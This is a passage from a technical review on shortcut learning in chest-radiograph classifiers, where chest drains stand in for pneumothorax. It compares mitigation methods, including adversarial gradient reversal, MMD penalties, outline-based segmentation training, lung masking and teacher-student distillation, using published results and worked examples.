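No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same network with and without a drain output and then compared the two on misaligned cases. *CARE-X* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a model that answers questions about radiographs in text. Its developers added three outputs, for abnormalities, badly placed tubes and lines, and the location of findings. The model with these outputs did better on classification and on all eight measures of localization than an otherwise identical model without them. But the developers added all three together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tube-and-line output. Better overall results also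 don't show that the model relies less on devices.

*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) separates drains from disease more thoroughly than a second final layer does. A language model split the reports of 203,602 examinations into passages about 19 concepts, including chest drains and pneumothorax. The network then learned a separate feature vector for each concept by matching it to the relevant passages. It detected chest drains with an AUROC of 0.955, even though the encoder stayed frozen. The encoder evidently represented drains well enough already, which makes it less likely that a device task would teach the model something new or give it too much information about devices.

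On CheXpert images with outlines drawn by radiologists, the network had an AUROC of 0.973 for pneumothorax, but the point it highlighted most strongly was inside the outlined pneumothorax only 10% of the time (95% interval, 0 to 30%). Drexel and colleagues think that the images were too coarse to show the thin pleural line, and that the network probably recognized pneumothorax from its context, including chest tubes and differences between the two lungs. They did not compare patients with and without chest tubes, so this is only a suspicion. But the separate vectors all use the same encoder, and nothing prevents the pneumothorax vector from encoding a chest tube.

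### Uses for the device output

Even if a device output does not improve the disease score, it can supply group labels for balancing or group DRO, as the drain detector of Zhao and colleagues did. A separate detector is safer for this. In a shared network, the device layer can use signs of pneumothorax to predict a drain, for the same reason that the disease layer uses the drain to predict pneumothorax. It would then tend to predict drains in untreated patients, whose group labels most need to be correct. A separate detector can avoid this if its training examples are balanced by disease and drain.

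Device predictions can also help pick out cases for review. Graf and colleagues searched 20,000 studies for those where the pneumothorax models found disease, the tube classifier found no tube and the radiologist's report did not mention pneumothorax. The tube check excludes patients whose doctors already know about the problem. Sixty-two studies met all three criteria, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them. This method still misses untreated patients whose pneumothorax scores are too low, so it depends on a disease model that can detect pneumothorax when no drain is present.

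A hospital can also use the device output to choose which correction to apply to a score. Kina and Petersen's recalibration method adjusts scores differently for patients with and without a drain, so it requires every new patient's drain status. In the worked example, the correction should raise the score of the undrained patient with the faint line from 40% to 67%. If the device output wrongly indicates a drain, the correction lowers the score to 18% instead.

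## Removing device information from the model's representation

A device-prediction task pushes the encoder to represent drains more clearly. Adversarial training uses the same kind of network, with one encoder and separate outputs for disease and device, but trains the encoder to make the device output fail. If the encoder's features contain no information about the drain, the disease output can't use the drain to predict disease.

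### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the usual technique for a different problem, getting a network trained on one collection of images to work on another. They added a second output that predicted which collection an image came from, and reversed the gradient from that output during training. With this method, a network trained on plain handwritten digits correctly read 81% of digits blended into photographs, compared with 57% without the second output.

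To apply the technique to drains, a developer replaces the collection label with the device label. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into features.
2. The disease layer and a device predictor (the "adversary") both read these features, and the program computes a loss for each.
3. The disease layer and the device predictor each adjust their own weights to reduce their own loss, so the device predictor gets better at finding drains.
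4. Both losses send a gradient back to the encoder, which indicates how the features should change to reduce that loss. The disease gradient arrives unchanged. The program multiplies the device gradient by −λ on the way, so the encoder changes its features to make the device loss *larger*.

Suppose one feature tends to be high in images with a drain, and the device predictor uses it. The ordinary gradient would raise the feature further in those images and lower it in the rest. The reversed gradient does the opposite, so the feature's values in the two groups of images move closer until it no longer distinguishes the groups.

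In symbols, training looks for

min over encoder and disease layer, max over device predictor: *L*_disease − λ *L*_device

The device predictor maximizes this expression by minimizing *L*_device, while the encoder is trained to make *L*_disease small and *L*_device large. The strength parameter λ controls the trade-off between disease accuracy and removing information about the drain. With λ = 0, the encoder is trained in the standard way, and with a negative λ, it is also trained to help predict the device.

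The gradients from an untrained device predictor are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 using λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10*p*)) − 1, where *p* is the completed fraction of training. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

### Why full independence conflicts with diagnosis

When drains and disease tend to occur together, the diagnosis helps predict whether a drain is present. Suppose an encoder recorded only whether each of the 400 images in the worked example was diseased or healthy, and was always correct. A device predictor could then predict "drain" for every diseased image and "no drain" for every healthy one, and it would be right 75% of the time.

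To remove this information, the encoder has to make every feature value equally common among patients with and without a drain. The best it could do is something like this:

| Feature value | 200 patients with a drain | 200 patients without a drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Diseased" | 50 diseased | 50 diseased |
| "Healthy" | 50 healthy | 50 healthy |
| "Unclear" | 100 diseased | 100 healthy |

The features now contain no information about the drain, but the disease layer performs at chance on the 200 unclear images, misclassifying half of them. Its overall accuracy is 75%, no better than that of the pure drain rule. The disease score also still depends on the drain. Healthy patients with a drain always get the value "healthy", while two-thirds of healthy patients without one get "unclear" and so a higher score.

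Whether training ends up there depends on λ. The next table gives the value of *L*_disease − λ *L*_device for three kinds of features, assuming that the lungs reveal the disease perfectly. Training pushes the model toward the features with the lowest value in each column.

| What the features record | Disease loss | Device loss | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease and drain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
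| Disease only | 0 | 0.56 | **−0.06** | **−0.56** | −5.62 |
| The three values above | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.28 | −0.35 | **−6.58** |

The two smaller values of λ remove the drain information from the features and preserve the diagnosis, while λ = 10 damages the diagnosis. However, real lung signs are often faint, and a small λ may then fail to remove the drain information. If the lungs showed no signs at all, encoding the drain would lower the disease loss by 0.13 and add a penalty of 0.69λ to the encoder's loss, so any λ below about 0.19 would leave the drain information in the features.

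The conflict extends beyond this example. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when features are independent of group membership, the error rate in at least one of two groups must be at least half the difference between the groups' base rates. With disease rates of 75% and 25%, this minimum is 25%, which is the error found here. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) adds that the combined error grows as the features get closer to independence. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a similar lower bound for networks trained on one image collection and applied to another, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when the collections have different label distributions.

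### Independence within each disease class

The developer can avoid this conflict by requiring only that the features not indicate who has a drain among patients with the same disease status. The perfect encoder meets this condition because it gives all 200 diseased images one value and all 200 healthy images another. For a yes-or-no classifier, the condition means that sensitivity and the false alarm rate are the same with and without a drain.

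A developer can train one device predictor on diseased images and another on healthy ones, or give a single predictor the disease label as an extra input. Either way, the diagnosis is already accounted for, so the encoder can't make the device harder to predict by obscuring the diagnosis. Balancing the four groups (diseased or healthy, with or without a drain) first also works, because the diagnosis then no longer helps predict whether a drain is present.

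Removing information about real drains can still conflict with detecting disease, because treatment changes the lungs. Suppose 60% of drained pneumothoraces are thin rims of air, compared with 20% of undrained ones. The width of the rim then predicts the drain even among diseased patients, so a strong penalty would push the encoder to discard information about width. The classifier could lose features it needs to recognize small pneumothoraces.

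#### CDAN

Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) developed a well-known method, the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*. Its adversary receives each feature multiplied by each of the classifier's predicted probabilities. If an image has the features (2, 1) and the classifier gives it a 90% probability of disease, the adversary receives (1.8, 0.9) for "diseased" and (0.2, 0.1) for "healthy". Even a linear adversary can therefore weight the same feature differently in diseased-looking and healthy-looking images, which it could not do if it received the features and predictions as a simple list.

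The multiplication makes the input longer. With 1,024 features and two possible diagnoses, the input has 2,048 numbers. If it would have more than 4,096, Long and colleagues use random projections to shorten it.

CDAN uses predictions because it was designed for adapting to a new collection that has no labels. In drain data, every training image has a disease label, and using the true label is safer because if early predictions simply follow the drain, they reveal it regardless of what the features contain. Kina and Petersen tested CDAN on real drains, where it ranked just behind their own in-training methods, which instead penalize the score's dependence on the drain.

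### Matching feature distributions with MMD

A developer can also do without an adversary and directly penalize the difference between the features of patients with and without a drain. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of that difference. It starts from a similarity between two images' features that is 1 when they are identical and falls toward 0 with distance. The squared MMD is then

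average similarity of two images with a drain + average similarity of two images without one − 2 × average similarity of one image from each group

If the two groups have the same distribution of features, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable similarity function, the result is zero only when the distributions are the same.

Now take an encoder that outputs a single number, +1 or −1, and let the similarity of +1 and −1 be exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. In the worked example, the squared MMD is:

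| What the number records | Original data | Four groups weighted equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drain | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Disease | 0.43 | 0 |

On the original data, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalizes the model for a correct diagnosis, for the same reason that an unconditional adversary does. Weighting the data removes this penalty, but MMD still penalizes the model for encoding the drain.

Computing MMD separately for diseased and healthy images would also remove it, but each training batch would need enough images from all four groups. A random batch of 32 from the worked example contains about four images from each misaligned group. If 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients had a drain, it would contain fewer than one from each on average.

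#### Combining weights and MMD

In *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their auxiliary label is the shortcut label, which the method needs only during training. It gives each image the balancing weight that keeps the original shares of disease and shortcut. Training then minimizes

weighted disease loss + α × weighted MMD²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, weighting alone removes the shortcut if there is enough data. With limited data, a few heavily weighted images make the result noisy, and the MMD penalty reduces that noise by ruling out many classifiers that use the shortcut.

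A network can overfit the MMD penalty, making the MMD smaller on training images than on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore first discard every candidate model whose weighted MMD on validation images differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. The first step needs a reasonably large validation set, because even a large difference may not reach significance when there are few misaligned images.

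In their test on CheXpert, 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the training set had pneumonia. The AUROCs, averaged over five repetitions, were:

| Training | Sex linked to pneumonia, as in training | Link removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD within each disease class | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and MMD | 0.85 | 0.75 |

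MMD without weights gave fairly steady results, but it scored 0.10 below the combined method on data like the training set. This gap was predicted, because unweighted MMD penalizes the model for a correct diagnosis. Class-conditional MMD should have avoided the gap, but the researchers suspect that small batches made its estimates unstable. The figures for standard training are the least certain, with standard errors above 0.06.

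The method assumes that the shortcut and the disease are correlated without either causing the other, and that the disease looks the same whatever the value of the shortcut. These assumptions fit a patient's sex better than a chest drain, because doctors insert a drain because of a pneumothorax, and the drain then shrinks it. The penalty may still help with drains, but it is no longer guaranteed to remove only irrelevant information.

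### An early test with radiograph view

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) is an early demonstration of adversarial training on chest radiographs. The shortcut it addresses is the direction of the X-ray beam. In the CheXpert training data, 3.9% of back-to-front images showed pneumonia, compared with 2.1% of front-to-back images.

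Their adversary predicted the view from only the final pneumonia score, a single number, rather than from the encoder's features. The team first trained the classifier and the adversary separately, then alternated between them. They trained the adversary for a full pass through the data while the classifier stayed fixed, then trained the classifier on one batch. This kept the adversary close to its best performance throughout.

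The table compares AUROC on CheXpert with AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital:

| Training | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View added as an input to the final layer | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Discarding images to match pneumonia rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training lost 0.044 at the original hospital and gained 0.036 at the new one. Matching did worse than standard training at both hospitals, probably in part because it discarded 35% of the training images. The poor result for weighted sampling is harder to explain, though it varied a lot between the three training runs.

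After adversarial training, a neural network could no longer predict a radiograph's view from the pneumonia score better than chance. The encoder's features still separated the two views clearly, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the one that separated normal from abnormal images. The pneumonia score had therefore largely stopped depending on the view.

The team also tested whether an adversary could detect a model's reliance on the view. They built four training sets in which pneumonia was equally common in both views, or 2, 10 or 100 times as common in one as in the other. After standard training, the adversary could predict the view from the pneumonia score with an AUROC of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.94, respectively. Some of this is unavoidable when pneumonia is more common in one view, because the diagnosis then gives some information about the view. But because only 5% of the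 images showed pneumonia, even a perfect pneumonia score would predict the view with an AUROC of 0.55 at 100 to 1.

These results may not carry over to drains. The adversary was trained to enforce full independence from view, which caused little unavoidable error because the pneumonia rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between views. By the theorem above, that error was only 0.9%, compared with 25% in the worked example. View also changes the whole image, whereas a drain is a thin line that may overlap the disease.

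### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Müller and Berens compared several ways of removing shortcut information in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used three datasets, in which the shortcuts were line thickness in handwritten digits, artificial noise in retinal scans, and patient sex in CheXpert images used to detect pleural effusion. In each training set, 95% of the images fitted the shortcut. None of the shortcuts was a real device.

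Apart from standard training, oversampling and an adversary with gradient reversal, the benchmark covered three methods that split the features. The encoder output four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the shortcut, and a penalty discouraged any dependence between the pairs. The penalties were:

- **Distance correlation**, which checks whether images that are far apart in one pair of numbers also tend to be far apart in the other.
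- **Mutual information**, which a further neural network has to estimate during training.
- **MMD** between the two pairs of numbers.

The table below shows the results for effusion. "Reversed" means 95% of the test images contradicted the shortcut. The fourth column shows how often a nearest-neighbor classifier correctly identified the patient's sex from the features used to predict disease, where 50% is chance.

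| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, reversed | Sex recovered | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversary, oversampling | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
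| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information, oversampling | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD, oversampling | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

Oversampling alone did almost as well as the best methods and trained in two minutes. Adding distance correlation made the features much less informative about sex but raised the reversed AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, adding it helped more, raising the reversed AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. Mutual information gave similar results but was slow, taking over eight hours on the digits compared with about a minute for standard training.

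On effusion, the adversary did better than standard training but worse than oversampling alone, even when the two were combined. On the retinal scans, its reversed AUROC was slightly higher than oversampling's (0.93 compared with 0.90), but the difference was within the variation between runs. Without oversampling, the adversary's results on effusion got worse once more than 90% of the training images fitted the shortcut. This is expected when an adversary enforces full independence, because doing so conflicts more with diagnosis as the correlation grows.

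The weak results for MMD aren't evidence against the method of Makar and colleagues, which compares the features of patients with and without the shortcut. The benchmark instead compared the encoder's two pairs of numbers. If the encoder output the same two numbers twice, the distributions of the pairs would match and the penalty would be zero, even though each pair would fully determine the other.

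For drains, the benchmark mainly suggests trying balancing first and treating removal as an addition to it. This conclusion is tentative because the encoders had far fewer features than usual, and Müller and Berens selected models by validation loss, which can favor the shortcut. They also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once it can no longer use the first.

### How removal fails and how to notice

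A high device loss in the training log can mean that the features no longer encode the drain or that the device predictor (the adversary) is too weak to detect it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted". The remedy is to freeze the trained encoder and train a new device predictor from scratch, preferably testing it on unseen images. If the new predictor detects the drain, a larger adversary, a different λ or several adversaries at once may help, though none of these worked best in every case.

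In the worked example, the device loss is 0.69 for a predictor with no information and 0.56 for one given only the diagnosis. A loss well above 0.69 means that the predictor is confidently wrong, so the features still contain information about the drain, and the predictor has not yet adjusted to the encoder's latest change. Likewise, an AUROC of 0.1 for the drain indicates as much information about it as an AUROC of 0.9.

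Training can become unstable if the encoder and the device predictor keep overtaking each other. The device loss then swings up and down, and the disease loss may jump with it. Two checkpoints a few minutes apart can differ widely in how much they rely on the drain. Raising λ slowly, as Ganin and Lempitsky did, or giving the adversary more updates than the classifier, as Janizek and colleagues did, should stabilize training. Stable losses don't prove that the method worked, however. Long and colleagues note that the distributions may still differ even when the adversary cannot tell them apart.

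**Loss of disease features.** An excessive λ raises the disease loss in all four groups. With a smaller λ, the damage can appear late in training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes digit experiments in which accuracy on the new collection rose quickly and then fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. The fall was larger when the label distributions of the two collections differed more. For drains, the similar warning sign is that misaligned AUROC on the validation set peaks and then declines while the training loss still looks good. A developer who logs only the average disease loss would miss this decline.

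**A linear adversary can miss device information.** Suppose two features, each +1 or −1, are equal in images with a drain and opposite in images without one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone predicts the drain, and a logistic regression on both learns weights of zero. A small neural network can still recover the drain perfectly, and so could a disease layer with more than one stage. The new device predictor should therefore be nonlinear. The 2026 benchmark used linear prediction layers, which may be why a nearest-neighbor classifier could still recover sex 69% of the time after adversarial training.

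The opposite mistake is to conclude from a successful device predictor that the representation encodes the device itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that such predictors also use features that merely correlate with their target, even in a setting designed to prevent this. On the worked example's data, a predictor given only a perfect diagnosis would score 75% on drains. Testing diseased and healthy patients separately stops the predictor from relying on diagnosis, but it could still predict drains from ECG wires or the size of the pneumothorax.

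## Teaching the model where the disease is

Supervision by location requires a record of where the disease is, but not the record of which images show a drain that balancing, group DRO and adversarial removal all need. An annotator outlines the pneumothorax or traces the pleural line, and the network learns to mark that area as well as to classify the image. A network that has learned only to find drains does badly in training, because most of a drain usually lies outside the area the network should mark.

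A network trained only on image labels can use any part of the image that predicts the label. *Beyond Classification* (2026) trained an encoder on breast ultrasound images this way, then tested it on images showing only the background or only the lesion. Features from the background separated the diagnoses almost as well as features from the full image (silhouette scores of 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect separation). Features from the lesion alone scored only 0.25, though lesion-only images also look unlike anything in the training set.

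### A combined loss

A network of this kind adds a decoder, which turns the encoder's features back into a map giving each pixel a probability of disease. Training minimizes

*L* = *L*_class + *b* × *L*_pixel

where *L*_class is the usual loss on the image label, *L*_pixel is the average loss over all pixels, and *b* sets the importance of location. Pixels inside the outline have the label 1 and all others 0. Healthy images need no drawing because every pixel is 0, and a diseased image without an outline can still contribute to *L*_class.

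In the worked example, 150 of the 200 patients with a drain have a pneumothorax. Suppose that a tenth of each of those 150 drains lies inside the pneumothorax, and 40% lies inside a rectangle drawn around it. More precise annotation then makes the drain a worse guide to the label:

| Annotation | Area that counts as diseased | Share of drain pixels in that area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image label | Whole image | 75% |
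| Box | Rectangle around the pneumothorax | 30% |
| Outline | Pneumothorax only | 7.5% |

The annotator doesn't have to label drains or even know they are a problem. ECG wires, printed text and image borders also lie mostly outside the outline, so the same annotation may discourage shortcuts that nobody has identified.

If a separate final layer produces the disease score, it can still use the drain, just as it can after a device-prediction task. A safer design computes the score from the map, for example by reporting disease when enough pixels exceed a threshold. Hooper, Chen and colleagues compared the two designs on chest radiographs, skin photographs and CT scans of the neck in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* (2023). Computing the score from the map gave a higher mean AUROC on all three, but the comparison did not evaluate misaligned cases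 separately.

Even a perfect map can depend on the drain, because the network uses the whole image to score each pixel. If the faint line near the edge of the patient's lung marks a pneumothorax whenever the patient has one, the best possible score for the line's pixels is still 40% without a drain and 86% with one. Location training helps mainly by teaching the network to extract better evidence from the lungs. If that evidence had a likelihood ratio of 50 instead of 2, the drain would hardly change the score, which would be 94% without a drain and 99% with one.

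### The Munich comparison

Rueckel and colleagues tested outlines on real drains in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*. Their test set had 3,062 radiographs of patients lying on their backs, 760 of them with pneumothorax. In 677 of those the pneumothorax was on one side only, and 75% of these patients had a drain, compared with 13% of the 2,302 patients without pneumothorax. The team compared CheXNet with three prototypes:

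| Algorithm | Training images | With pneumothorax | Share of those with an outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXNet | 112,120 | 2,793 | 0% |
| Algorithm 0 | 297,541 | 4,992 | 0% |
| Algorithm 1 | 112,120 | 4,992 | 47% |
| Algorithm 2 | 75,067 | 3,993 | 100% |

Algorithms 1 and 2 have two stages. A localization module estimates where the lung's surface has come away from the chest wall, and a classification module then produces a score for the image. For one-sided pneumothorax, the AUROCs were as follows, with the pure drain rule added for comparison:

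| | Pneumothorax without drain | Pneumothorax with drain | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.601 | 0.767 | 0.726 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.877 |
| Pure drain rule | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The algorithms without outlines reached at most 0.778 overall. A program that only looked for a drain would therefore have beaten every algorithm except Algorithm 2 on this test set.

Algorithm 2 narrowed the gap between patients with and without a drain from 0.166 to 0.061. On misaligned cases, Algorithm 1 did no better than chance for pneumothoraces of any size. Algorithm 2 did significantly better than Algorithm 1 on these cases when the pneumothorax was larger than 1 cm. Above that size, drains in the diseased patients no longer significantly affected Algorithm 2's performance, but only 101 untreated cases were that large, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Drains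 still affected its performance on smaller pneumothoraces. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that this is because many were too small to outline and so were left out of the training set.

The outlines may not account for all of the improvement. More than half of Algorithm 2's training images came from various clinical sites instead of public collections. Experts had verified all its positive cases, whereas about half of Algorithm 1's positive cases had labels that software extracted from reports. Either change could have weakened the shortcut or improved detection in general. Graf and colleagues trained a classifier on image labels from several hospitals, without outlines, and it also did equally well on images with and without drains.

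In addition, 3.4% of Algorithm 2's training images came from the hospital that supplied the test set. Among the 3,993 positive training images, the share may have been as high as 19%, because the hospital had set aside 766 pneumothorax images for training. Some patients may also have been in both the training and test sets, because the team describes splitting the data by image rather than by patient, and the hospital's 1,526 pneumothorax images came from only 1,066 patients.

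Outlining some of the positive cases may not be enough. Algorithm 1 had 2,349 outlines and still depended heavily on drains, perhaps because its other positive cases had only image labels. The team also proposes that outlines could suppress "hidden" confounders such as other catheters, but it investigated only drains.

### Labels, boxes and outlines

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, compared levels of annotation on the same images. They used the SIIM-ACR collection, which has 12,047 chest radiographs, 2,669 of them with an outlined pneumothorax. One network learned from image labels, one from boxes and one from outlines. The comparison also included JTT and GEORGE, which clusters a first network's features to guess the groups and then applies group DRO. The AUROCs, averaged over three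 training runs, were:

| Training | All test images | Misaligned cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image labels | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Image labels, JTT | 0.926 | 0.559 |
| Image labels, GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

The five methods differ by only 0.024 on the full test set but by 0.365 on misaligned cases. Outlines improved performance on both.

Some of the difference between image labels and outlines may come from other changes in training. The networks trained on boxes and outlines used a newer encoder, a higher learning rate and randomly distorted training images, while the standard image-label network used none of these. Boxes and outlines can be compared more directly because those two networks followed the same procedure. Using outlines instead of boxes raised the misaligned AUROC by 0.10.

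A second test on real drains gave a similar result. Hooper and colleagues used CANDID, a collection of 19,237 chest radiographs, and found a misaligned AUROC of 0.84 for a network trained on outlines, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary classifier. Training on outlines also made sensitivity depend less on the pneumothorax's location in the chest, though nobody had targeted this dependence. Sensitivity ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 across locations for the classifier, but only from 0.87 to 0.94 for the network trained on outlines.

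No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison of image labels and outlines on real drains, though Kina and Petersen report that a correction to the scores outperformed the box version on SIIM-ACR.

#### What the annotation costs

Saab and colleagues estimated the cost of annotation by counting the clicks a clinician makes after finding the disease: one for an image label, two for a box and about 45 for an outline. At one second per click and $100 an hour, annotating 10,000 positive images would cost $280 more with boxes than with image labels, and $12,200 more with outlines. Outlines probably cost more than this in practice, since clinicians also have to decide where faint edges run.

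The team then reduced the number of training images, half of which showed pneumothorax. The misaligned AUROCs were:

| Training images | Boxes | Outlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.654 | 0.656 |
| 1,100 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| 2,200 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| Full set | 0.720 | 0.820 |

With 600 images, boxes did as well as outlines at a small fraction of the price. Beyond 2,200 images, adding more boxes helped little, while adding more outlines continued to improve the result. Even 300 outlined pneumothoraces raised the misaligned AUROC 0.20 above that of the network trained on image labels, and by the same estimate they would cost about $370 extra.

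When a developer can outline only a small number of images, training can also use images without outlines. Hooper and colleagues trained a first network on the outlined images, used it to outline the rest, and trained a second network on both sets. They used the image labels to correct the first network's outlines, erasing any in healthy patients and discarding diseased images in which it had found nothing. This improved overall results when outlines were scarce. However, if the first network misses untreated pneumothoraces, which have no drain, the last step discards the images that contradict the shortcut. A developer should check which discarded images lack a drain, count them, and have someone outline them by hand.

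### When the drain lies inside the disease

Location training works less well when the shortcut overlaps the disease. A doctor inserts a drain into the air around the lung, so its tip often lies within the outlined pneumothorax. Saab and colleagues point out that even without any overlap, a drain's position indicates where the pneumothorax is likely to be. Both effects may help explain why the misaligned AUROC of 0.820 was still well below the overall 0.933. The gap may also exist because treated pneumothoraces were more severe to begin with and are therefore easier to outline.

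The same study gives a clearer example from photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcuts included hair, gel bubbles and rulers. The network trained on outlines depended most on the features that overlapped the lesions most, such as hair, and least on dark image corners, which rarely overlapped a lesion. Training on boxes gave no benefit, with an AUROC of 0.305 compared with 0.359 for image labels and 0.727 for outlines. The boxes covered about 50% more area than the outlines and so included more of the shortcuts.

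An annotator could leave a drain's pixels out of the outline, or the developer could ignore them in the loss. Either would stop rewarding the network for marking the tip. But both require someone to mark the drain, so the method would lose the advantage of not needing device labels, and the drain would still indicate where to look.

### Masking or cropping to the lungs

Removing everything outside the lungs before classification also uses location, but it takes less work because nobody has to outline the disease. Masking blacks out the pixels outside an automatically drawn lung outline, while cropping keeps a rectangle around the lungs.

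This works for text in the corners of the image but not for most of a chest drain. A pneumothorax lies outside the lung, so a mask has to include both the lung and the space around it. *Leveraging Anatomical Constraints with Uncertainty for Pneumothorax Segmentation* (2023) calls this combined region the "lung+ space". The drain also ends in the space around the lung, so a mask wide enough to preserve the pneumothorax preserves much of the drain, and a tighter mask may remove both. ECG wires that cross the lungs also remain visible.

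Azimi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also note, in *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation*, that the parts of the lung that automatic outlining programs miss are mostly those that contain essential information about the abnormality. They therefore cropped the images to a rectangle instead of masking them. Their classifier distinguished normal radiographs from those with pneumonia or COVID-19 with an accuracy of 0.946, but that figure doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on devices. Masking can also create a new shortcut. If the program traces only the inflated part of a collapsed lung, the model can learn to recognize the disease from the shape of the mask, which may change with a different masking program.

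It is still unclear whether masking helps, even with newer segmentation models. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that the effect depended on the classifier and the task. Masking was useful for identifying normal radiographs but did not necessarily help distinguish specific abnormalities.

*Learning To Focus* (2026) leaves the image intact and adds a penalty based on how much of the network's attention falls inside and outside the relevant anatomy. A frozen segmentation model supplies the anatomical mask, so nobody has to draw one. Because the penalty compares total attention in the two areas, small errors at the mask's edges matter less. For pneumothorax, though, attention to a drain inside the chest would count as attention to the relevant anatomy.

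Penalties can use the disease outline instead, but they may not improve accuracy. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that training a network to focus only on abnormal regions did no better than standard training on medical images. Saab and colleagues may have found otherwise because they trained a network to draw the outline, which gives it a label for every pixel to learn from, rather than restricting what a classifier can use.

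### Learning from a teacher trained on cleaner images

Developers who can't obtain outlines may still be able to collect a small set of images without devices. Boland and colleagues use a method called distillation, in which a "teacher" model trained on such a set guides a "student" model as it learns from a much larger, biased set. The method doesn't show the student where the disease is, but it works without device labels on the large set.

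The method attaches probes at several depths of both networks. The student minimizes

*L* = *L*_class + Σ *D*(*p_i*, *q_i*)

where *p_i* and *q_i* are the student's and teacher's predictions at depth *i*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. If a shortcut leads the student to predict disease with 95% probability while the teacher predicts 60%, the penalty is 0.33. After each pass through the data, the program freezes the student's encoder and retrains its probes, so that they reflect its current features.

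Boland and colleagues tested this on pneumothorax in CheXpert, adding a small square to the images as the shortcut. The teacher learned from 20% of the data, without squares, and the student learned from the rest. The table shows the difference in sensitivity between aligned and misaligned cases, ideally 0. The percentages show how closely the square correlated with the disease in training.

| Training | Fixed square, 95% | Moving square, 95% | Fixed square, 75% | Moving square, 75% |
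| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Group DRO | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| JTT | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Distillation | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Distillation's advantage was largest for the strongest shortcuts and much smaller for a moving square at 75%, the shortcut of the four that probably most resembles a real drain. The comparison also favors distillation because its teacher had clean images, while the other methods trained on images with the shortcut and used recommended settings without further tuning.

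Matching the teacher at several layers was essential. When the fixed square predicted the disease perfectly, the sensitivity gap was 0.66 if the student matched only the teacher's final output, and 0.08 if it also matched five intermediate layers. On images from another hospital, the student performed about as well as a network trained without any shortcut, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 across the different shortcuts, compared with 0.74.

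The teacher's images don't have to be completely free of the shortcut. When 15% of the teacher's diseased images contained the moving square, the student still performed about as well as a network trained without the shortcut. The fixed square and noise spread across the image each did noticeable harm at 5%. Boland and colleagues therefore advise removing the most conspicuous shortcuts first, including treatment devices.

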